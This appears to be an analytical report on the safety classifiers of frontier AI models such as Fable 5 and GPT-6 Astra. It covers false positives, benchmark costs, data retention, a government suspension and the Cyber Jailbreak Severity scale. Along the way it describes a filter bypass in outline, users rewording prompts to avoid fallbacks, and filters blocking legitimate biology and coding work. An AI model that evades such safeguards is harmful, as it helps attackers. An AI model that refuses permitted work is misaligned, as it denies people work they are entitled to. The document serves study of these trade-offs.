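| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Proof-of-concept exploits (dual use) | 97.6% not completed | The same 97.6%, if the user is authorised | Task | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Help with evading biosecurity screening | 100% | – | Request | SecureBio |

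The column for harmful requests has many rates between 95% and 100%, but the column for harmless requests has no exact rate for any affected field. The high rates also can't be compared with one another, because they measure different things. Stopping 95% of the tasks of an attacker with 400 chances may well be harder than blocking 100% of single requests.

Developers have reasons for publishing so little about how often their filters block harmless requests. They have to decide which real requests were harmless, and people disagree about dual-use work. A very high rate in biology would also be bad publicity. But Anthropic has already sampled and graded defensive coding sessions, and it could do the same with requests from clinicians, students and laboratory researchers.

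### What an adequate evaluation would contain

A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to judge its filter would publish:

- the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless ones blocked, for the same version of the filter at the same threshold;
- the harmless rate within each affected field, with everyday questions separate from professional work, per request and per session;
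- absolute rates next to any percentage reduction, with the number of test cases and the uncertainty;
- where the test requests came from and who labelled them, with people checking a sample of any labels that an AI model assigned;
- for each attack test, the exact model and filter, the testers' skill, hours and access, and every partial success;
- results for the model alone and for the complete system, so that a strong filter can't hide a weak model;
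- findings from at least one outside group that finished its work before release and could publish in its own words.

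## Measuring what false positives cost users

To decide how cautious its filter should be, a developer needs to know how much each block harms the user, as well as how many harmless requests are blocked. The user may get a worse answer, lose time on an interrupted task, or trust the product less, and some users leave. Benchmarks measure the worse answers fairly well. The public evidence on the other effects consists mainly of complaints, studies of other chatbots, and spending figures that reflect much more than the filters.

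### Worse answers

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the difference between their scores on a test shows roughly how much the filters lower performance. Fable's scores include tasks where an Opus model took over. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Test | Versions of Mythos and Fable | Mythos | Fable | Opus, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
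| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |

The filters made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes to real software, or on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. They made a larger difference on Terminal-Bench, where the model does technical jobs by typing commands. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, including some in computational biology that a biology filter might well flag.

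The 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 10 points. The 3-point gap between the earlier models could easily be due to chance.

A customer choosing a model may care more about the comparison with Opus 5, which is cheaper to run. On this test, Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 beat it by 3.5, so the filters removed about 60% of the advantage that the customer pays extra for.

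The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results suggest that a developer can't estimate the loss just from how often the filter fires. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, the filter fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5 overall, so having it finish a fifth of the attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Chance could explain the larger drop, since each model made only 445 attempts. But the filter may also fire most often on tasks where the stronger model has the biggest advantage, and a model that takes over partway may do worse than one that started the task.

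How much a user loses from a fallback also depends on the task. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Judging by these scores, one mistaken block during a very difficult job may hurt a programmer more than a biologist, even though biologists trigger the filter far more often.

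The replacement model may also behave slightly worse. In Anthropic's automated audits of Fable 5.1 with the filters on, falling back slightly lowered results on several measures of conduct because the replacement was less well aligned. Users also still pay for requests that the filter reroutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

### Refusals without a fallback

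The loss is much larger when no other model answers the blocked request. Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI, which ran the test, got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports. Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5 was 94.1%. Compared with that score, a user with the fallback switched on lost about one point, while a program that received refusals lost more than 38.

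The fallback works this well on GPQA because the test has become easy for the best models, including Opus. It helps less with harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

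A filter can also block a whole category of ordinary engineering work. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code. In June Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score because the cybersecurity filter blocked this kind of task. In September it reported 86.3% for Fable 5 and 87.6% for Fable 5.1. The filter had probably stopped blocking the task outright by then, although Opus may have written some of the solutions.

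Nobody appears to have published an independent test run both just before and just after Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter in July. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis comes closest. In June it recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests, mostly on science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In its September test of Fable 5.1, fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures measure different things for different models, so they don't show that fallbacks halved.

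Artificial Analysis also scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and 55.5% in September. A less intrusive filter could explain the rise, because Fable 5 had fallen back on 9% of those questions at launch. But the firm's overall score for Fable 5 meanwhile dropped from 64.9 to 62, which suggests that the firm had changed its methods too.

### Interrupted tasks

Benchmark scores don't measure the time people lose when a false positive stops their work. The clearest public cases involve biology and programming. They include the question about protein that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model and the one-line security fix that Õunapuu had to finish with another company's model. Complaints continued after Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. Antipov (2026) reported on July 4, in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (roughly, "They expected a breakthrough and got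 censorship"), that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

The professional testers who ran Agents' Last Exam had the same problem and reported that Fable 5's safeguards stopped about 35% of the tasks. The safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

Switching to a weaker model can affect far more than one answer. In Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, once the filter fired, Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task. If a ten-hour job works the same way and the filter fires after an hour, the weaker model handles the remaining nine hours.

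These cases show that the filters interrupted legitimate work, but not how often. There also seem to be no public figures on how much time an interruption takes. A developer could estimate this from its own records by checking what users do after an interruption. Someone who accepts the weaker model's answer has lost little time, while someone who rewords the request six times and then starts again may have lost an hour.

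Rewording prompts can become a routine part of using the product. At launch, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) predicted that the first document most security teams shared would be a list of prompts that avoid the fallback. If teams do this, a count of blocks will miss the work of rewording. It will also fall as teams learn to avoid the filter, and the developer might take the lower count as a sign that the filter has improved.

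### Satisfaction and trust

Research on earlier chatbots gives a better idea of how people react to a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals that cited a technical limitation. People minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

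A broad filter blocks many requests that aren't sensitive at all, such as a pupil's biology question, and users are likely to find these refusals especially unreasonable.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a controlled study in which 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. How the model responded affected their opinions far more than their reason for asking did. Giving general information but leaving out details someone could act on reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

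A visible fallback may soften the reaction in a similar way, since the user still gets something useful. But the study did not test this, and a full answer from a weaker model isn't the same as a partial answer from a strong one. Both studies also measured immediate reactions, which may not predict whether people keep using the product. A user who tolerates each interruption may still leave after the twentieth, and one who dislikes a single refusal may be back the next day.

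Users can also lose trust when they don't know which model did the work. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. An ordinary programmer might not check the logs and could easily blame Fable for Opus's mistake. In June, Anthropic briefly tried to secretly weaken some answers, which gave users a stronger reason for doubt, but no public survey shows how many trust Fable less as a result.

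### Evidence that users leave

The most direct report of attrition comes from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models. He told Axios in September that users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, without numbers, and people who pay for a routing service are probably more willing than most to switch models. A customer who wants to rely less on Claude may also still use it for most tasks.

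Ramp, which processes businesses' payments, has data on what they buy. Its report *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that over about a month in the summer, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's leading model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026), which also used Ramp's data, reported that Fable's share of spending then stalled at around 11%.

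Ramp thinks Fable's share among businesses in general was probably even lower, because its sample leans towards technology companies. But according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, so Fable's low share doesn't mean that customers left the company.

These figures make it unlikely that many businesses left Anthropic, but they could miss a smaller shift. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays Anthropic for subscriptions or tokens, so a firm that moved its security work to a competitor but kept using Claude for everything else would still count.

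### Other explanations for Fable's low share

Ramp blames the price, and the evidence for this is strong. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Ramp puts it at about twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies had even less reason to pay for Fable after Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench, a programming test, at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Businesses have also told Ramp that they now make cheaper models the company-wide default. Willison also thinks Ramp's July figures support the idea that Fable's cost made it less popular.

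Anthropic also limited how much people could use the model. At launch, Fable 5 used up subscribers' allowance twice as fast as Opus, and their plans covered it only until June 22, after which they needed to buy credits. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that the model returned on July 1 with 50% usage limits as well as the new classifier. These limits probably discouraged many individuals, but they may explain less of Ramp's result, which covers tokens that companies buy.

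The June suspension could also have had a lasting effect. A company that builds a product on a model needs to know the model will stay available, and Fable 5 was suspended within days of its launch. Some cautious buyers may therefore have stayed with Opus even after Fable came back. Compulsory data retention kept other companies away regardless of price.

The filters alone are unlikely to explain why companies bought 94% of their Anthropic tokens for other models. They fired in under 5% of sessions at launch, so most users probably rarely encountered them. Their effect could have been larger if a few blocks put people off using Fable for anything. In security firms and biology laboratories, where blocks were common, the filters may well have been the main reason to choose another model.

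No public data separates the filters' effect from these other causes. Comparing users who have been blocked with users who haven't would be misleading, because the people who use the model most are also blocked most. Blocked users might look especially loyal even if every block made them slightly more likely to leave.

Anthropic could get a better answer from its own records. When it narrowed the biology filter in August, the price and the retention rule stayed the same. It could compare how use changed after that among people who had often asked about health or biology and among similar users who had not. If use of Fable rose by, say, 12% in the biology group and 4% in the other, the narrower filter might account for the extra 8 percentage points. Anthropic would need to choose the groups based on users' activity before Fable's launch, since the filter may have changed what people asked.

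A developer should keep the user's loss separate from its own. If a customer cancels a $100-a-month subscription over false positives and buys a rival's product that is nearly as good, the developer loses the full $100 each month, but the customer only has the trouble of switching and a slightly worse product. Counting the full $100 as harm to users would exaggerate that harm.

### The 30-day retention rule

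Fable's safeguards also reduced some customers' privacy through the 30-day retention rule that began with Fable 5. The stored records help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many conversations and notice when someone is using a company's stolen password, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Before then, some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or answers. The new rule overrode these agreements for Fable traffic, and Forrester told its clients that they could not opt out. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Anthropic also uses the records to find mistaken blocks, so customers were giving up some privacy to help reduce these errors.

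According to an Anthropic help page, the rule affected organisations with zero-retention arrangements, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These organisations could still use Opus, because other Claude models kept their existing terms. The rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Many customers understood the reason for the rule but found it hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. When a new company starts storing a business's data, the business may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Strict rules can also limit who may see confidential legal documents or reports on the safety of medicines. Hospitals and other customers that handle US health records must check which setups their agreements allow, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

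For these customers, the retention rule could do much more harm than the filter's mistakes. A false positive affects one request or task. But if a law firm has promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents, the rule prevents it from using Fable on any of them, including tenancy agreements that have nothing to do with hacking or biology. None of this lost work would appear in a false positive rate, because the firm would never send the requests.

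The rule also made Fable harder to evaluate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. thezvi gave data retention and the biology blocks as reasons not to use Fable, but called it obviously the best model otherwise.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI was the first to offer a way around the problem. On August 19, it said it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, while the customer keeps its zero-retention protections.

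Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to businesses' complaints that they couldn't easily use the strongest models with sensitive information. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to introduce it in stages during the autumn.

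The records still exist under this system, but the customer can keep them in its own cloud storage and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the material. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

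The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* suggests that companies put off by the earlier policy might now try Fable 5.1. The new system should work well for a bank if a criminal steals an employee's password, because the bank is the victim and has good reason to act on an alert. It offers less protection if the bank's own staff are misusing the model, since they might be able to influence the investigation. It could also make the filter harder to improve. If Anthropic's employees can't read these customers' conversations, they have to rely more on the customers to report harmless requests that the filter blocked.

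Until the system is ready, Anthropic is giving eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For these customers, it is going without the stored records it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated attacks. This may be a reasonable risk with established companies whose identity Anthropic knows, but then Anthropic could perhaps have made the same exception for them in June.

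## Tightening or relaxing the filter after launch

Anthropic promised to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can" when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three weeks later, it made the cybersecurity filter stricter. It narrowed the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September, and by November both were blocking even less. OpenAI likewise expected its safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause less friction over time. The risk a developer takes in keeping such a promise depends on how it reduces the blocks.

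### Three kinds of change

A developer can announce fewer blocks after making the classifier more accurate, shortening the list of things it blocks, or making it less cautious. These changes differ in what else they let through.

Suppose a biology filter blocks a nurse's question about a blood test. If the rules already allow the question, the developer can retrain the classifier to recognise it. This makes the filter more accurate without giving anyone dangerous help they couldn't get before. If the rules block all of biology, the developer can narrow them to allow clinical questions. The model then gives help it used to withhold, and the developer is assuming that this help is harmless. If the developer only raises the blocking threshold from a score of 30 to 60, the nurse gets an answer, but so does anyone whose dangerous question scores 45.

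A shorter list of forbidden uses also changes what counts as a miss. Suppose users ask a model to carry out 1,000 searches for software flaws, half of them in source code. The rules forbid all of them, and the filter misses 10. If the developer then allows searches of source code, the model carries out those 500 plus about 5 that the filter misses. The number of searches it carries out rises from 10 to about 505, but the miss rate stays at 1% because the 500 allowed searches don't count as misses.

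### The record from June to November

Anthropic's updates to Fable usually combined several kinds of change.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of change | Published evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with almost all of biology blocked and a very wide safety margin in cybersecurity | Starting point | Attack tests before launch |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone after the US imposes export controls | Withdrawal | – |
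| July 1 | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flags more routine coding | More caution | The classifier blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | New biology rules cut fallbacks by about 85% in testing; dual-use research stays blocked | Shorter list, retrained classifier | A general assurance, with no rate |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws; Claude Code users see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session; the margin is wider than on Opus 5 | Shorter list, updated classifier | The filter flags all harmful test examples and resists an automated attacker about as well as before |
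| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% less than Fable 5.1 in early testing | The percentage fits any of the three | Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before |

Anthropic largely kept its promise, but biology users waited 59 days for the first big improvement and programmers waited 84. The July tightening came less than three weeks after the government's order. A developer can tighten a filter quickly by training it against one known technique and accepting more false positives. Relaxing it safely takes longer because the developer has to check that many kinds of attack still fail. Skilled staff are also scarce. In the month before launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

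### The suspension of June 12

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

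The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's filter, and it later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its partners in Project Glasswing. On the day of the order, the government had given Anthropic only a spoken description, though the company had also reviewed a report that it believed had led to the decision. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass.

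Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it, calling the episode a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent process and technical evidence.

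This account of the government's reasons comes from the company it was restricting, and officials may have had a stronger case than Anthropic described. They may also have had reason to act quickly. Axios noted at the launch that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Someone then got past the new safeguards within days. Officials could not tell from a report of a few minor flaws whether the same technique would also unlock serious attacks. If it did, waiting for tests could have led to irreversible damage, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on at any time.

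That argument supports a short pause better than an 18-day one. Anyone with the report could have tested other models on the same tasks to see what Fable added, as Anthropic later did.

Export controls were also a strange choice, because they restrict foreigners but a bypass works equally well for a criminal in the US. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign states. The way the government restored access is consistent with this. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, for a set of US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

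### The terms of the return

Anthropic resumed sales of Fable 5 on July 1 with a classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The technique still works in under 1% of cases, but Anthropic expects the answers in those cases to contain too little detail to help an attacker. The company warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

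Anthropic believed the original bypass had reached only the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. The new classifier therefore mostly stops the model from doing things that Anthropic did not consider dangerous. Adding it was still reasonable if the alternative was to keep the whole model off the market. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it shows little about how the filter would handle a new one.

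When the model returned, people insisted it had become less intelligent, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). An outside benchmarker took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This account comes from a personal blog, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own warning about false positives. It also suggests that a general warning may not be enough. Programmers might have understood what was happening sooner if Anthropic had published how often the stricter filter interrupted coding sessions, next to the earlier figure.

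Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Company staff will work alongside the government's testers. Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and give them its new safeguards to test. If this works, officials should find the next bypass before the public can use the model, and Anthropic can tighten the filter without withdrawing a product. The arrangement could also delay releases, or lead Anthropic to start with a broader filter to avoid a second suspension.

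### Rating how serious a bypass is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the Amazon bypass was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

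An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique helps with | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
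| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

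Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software. A jailbreak that lets a model find this flaw today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. The flaw's extreme danger in the past and the ease of copying the prompt do not affect the rating.

The versions of the example set in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, show why an assessor can't just add up the scores. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single flaw, even though it affected an enormous number of systems. Anthropic therefore treats the initial level as a minimum that assessors may raise. They may do so if the model has revealed a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, as Log4Shell was in 2021. They may also raise the level if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or if an attacker could combine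 it with another.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, the top of the scale. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0, the bottom of the scale.

The rating is meant to help developers decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor reports around the clock and has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. A developer could leave a bypass with the lowest rating, CJS-0, until the next routine retraining, or not fix it at all if the fix would block many harmless requests.

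Anthropic's tests found that the Amazon bypass gave attackers no capability gain, so it would rate CJS-0. An assessor using the scale would have seen no need to suspend the model, and perhaps no need for the stricter July classifier. This result favors Anthropic, which proposed the scale after the dispute began. The rating depends on comparing Fable with other models, and officials may not accept a comparison that only the developer has run. An agreed scale would help most if the government could run the comparison itself within a day or two.

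Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft proposal with the scoring systems that security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. The best known, CVSS, mainly rates how severe a flaw is, while a separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Anthropic's draft combines both in one number, which can understate the risk. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher found it and keeps it confidential, even though someone less trustworthy might find the same technique next week. A developer should therefore be careful about using the lower total as a reason to delay the repair.

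A bypass's rating, like the filter's boundary, can go out of date when the developer or a rival releases a stronger model, so developers need to rate known bypasses again before each release.

### The biology update of August 7

For the biology update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The main change was that the rules covered fewer topics, since the launch version had covered nearly the whole field, but Anthropic says the classifier also became better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones.

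Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways, which could have quite different implications. In August it said biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September it said the new filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Suppose the filter used to cause 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 800 for everyday questions and 200 for research. If the 85% reduction applies only to everyday questions, 120 of those fallbacks remain, along with all 200 for research. The total has fallen by 68%, and the filter is just as strict with researchers. If the reduction applies to all fallbacks, only 150 remain, so the filter must now let through at least 50 of the research requests it used to block, some of which could be dangerous.

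Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure in the August announcement. If 10 of the original 1,000 fallbacks came from harmful requests, we can't tell from the 85% figure or the word "generally" how many of those 10 the filter still catches. The update may well have been safe, since questions about lab results and school biology have little to do with weapons work. Miss rates measured on the same harmful requests before and after the change would have been much better evidence.

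### The cybersecurity update of September 1

The cybersecurity list also became shorter with Fable 5.1. Everyone can now use the model to look for flaws in source code, as they already could with Claude Opus 5. Requests for penetration testing, exploits or searches of compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

Anthropic's tests of the models without cybersecurity safeguards support drawing the line there. One internal test gives a model an entry point into open-source software, with no hints, and asks it to find a flaw and start turning it into an exploit. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Anthropic also tested how well the models could exploit known flaws in Firefox.

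| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% of trials | 80.0% of trials | 78.7% of trials |
| Reached the highest exploit score on that software | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Built a working Firefox exploit | 52.4% of trials | 88.4% of trials | 98.0% of trials |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models were much better at exploiting them. If Opus 5 already finds flaws for anyone who asks, blocking the same searches on Fable 5.1 protects very little. Blocking exploits still matters because the stronger model adds the most capability there. The test can't settle the issue completely, since two models could find flaws equally often while one finds more serious ones.

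Anthropic's 60% figure is even harder to interpret than the 85%. The Fable 5.1 announcement describes it once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to allowing searches for vulnerabilities. The old rules were intended to block some of those searches, so the figure combines corrected mistakes with a change of policy.

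The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then included the stricter July classifier, so the reduction since launch may be smaller than 60%. If that classifier had raised the number of interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is 40% fewer than at launch. Of the 90 interventions removed, 50 would only have offset the July increase. Anthropic hasn't given the figures needed to check this, though it says in the system card that it expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch.

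Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5, and on release day it also strengthened its defences against copying the model. New API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, which people had done to extract that thinking. An announcement of more precise safeguards can therefore also include stricter ones.

The evidence on misses was better than in August, because Anthropic published its tests with harmful requests and with the automated attacker alongside the 60% figure. Any developer that relaxes a filter should publish both kinds of test.

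### Do stronger models start with broader filters?

A developer might repeatedly relax the filter during a model's life, then start again with a broader one when a stronger model arrives. Anthropic's biology filters fit this pattern at first. The company introduced a narrow weapons filter with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it reported that it had halved the filter's false positives since May. By December, a research version of a successor filter was flagging only 0.05% of queries. Six months later, Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked.

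The next two releases don't fit this pattern. Fable 5.1 was stronger than Fable 5, but it launched with the same biology safeguards as the updated Fable 5 and a cybersecurity filter that interrupted people less. Fable 5.2 was stronger again, yet its filters blocked less in both fields in early testing.

Fable 5.2's biology tests show how a developer can relax a filter while the model improves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and agrees that the model remains below CB-2, the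 level at which it could replace rare experts.

This suggests that Anthropic broadens its filters when it thinks a model poses a new kind of danger, not whenever a model gets somewhat better. Fable 5 could give significant help to well-resourced biology groups and carry out several stages of a cyberattack. Its successors were more capable in the same ways. If the pattern holds, the next broad filter will come with a model that reaches CB-2 or the higher of the company's two cyber risk tiers, where a model conducts novel attacks entirely by itself. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but said it was getting closer to the higher one.

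OpenAI has also added restrictions when its models reached higher risk levels. It set out stronger biology safeguards in June 2025 and applied them the next month to ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as highly capable in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model at that level in cybersecurity, and the company began sending suspicious coding requests to a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity in September, and OpenAI released it with filters that kept most users from using it for advanced security work.

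Between those steps, OpenAI relaxed its rules mainly for people it had vetted, through the access programme it opened in February and extended to stronger models in April and May. Ordinary programmers gained little except the chance to apply. OpenAI did use reports of mistaken reroutes to train its classifier, but the documents describing these changes contain no series of percentage reductions like Anthropic's, so it is hard to say how much its public filters have relaxed.

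Both companies have run such filters for only about 18 months, and Fable has had three versions, so a single cautious launch could break the pattern.

### What pushes a filter each way

Some reasons to relax a filter don't involve accepting more danger. After launch, the developer can see from real traffic which harmless requests the filter blocks, and has time to rewrite the rules to allow them. Blocking a task also becomes less useful once other models will help with it. By September, Anthropic's own Opus 5 was helping anyone find flaws in source code, which removed most of the reason for blocking this on Fable.

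Customers push in the same direction. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios suggested that future releases might take the same approach, since a more intelligent model was no longer enough. Commercial pressure can lead to a better classifier or just a less cautious one, and either will please customers at first.

Vetted access can relieve this pressure without changing the public filter. By the time Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic was directing security and biomedical organisations to its expanded verification programmes. These programmes give blocked professionals another way to get access. They also let the company keep penetration testing and advanced biology closed to everyone else for longer, which hurts people who can't qualify.

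New bypasses, government orders and stronger models push developers to tighten the filter. These pressures tend to come suddenly, while complaints about false positives arrive every day. A student who is refused help with homework will complain, but an attacker who gets help with malware won't report it. Even a careful developer may therefore relax its filter bit by bit until a public failure forces it to tighten again. Fable's record doesn't show that this has happened, since better classifiers would also lead to fewer blocks, but the risk is a good reason to measure how many harmful requests the filter misses before each change.

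A developer can guard against relaxing the filter too far by deciding in advance what tests a new version must pass. It could keep a secret set of attacks, add every serious new bypass to it, and relax the filter only if the new version catches at least as many as the old one. If it deliberately shortens the list of what the filter blocks, it could report separately what the model will now do and which other public models already do it. An outside group could run the test, since a developer trying to win back customers has a reason to pass the new version.

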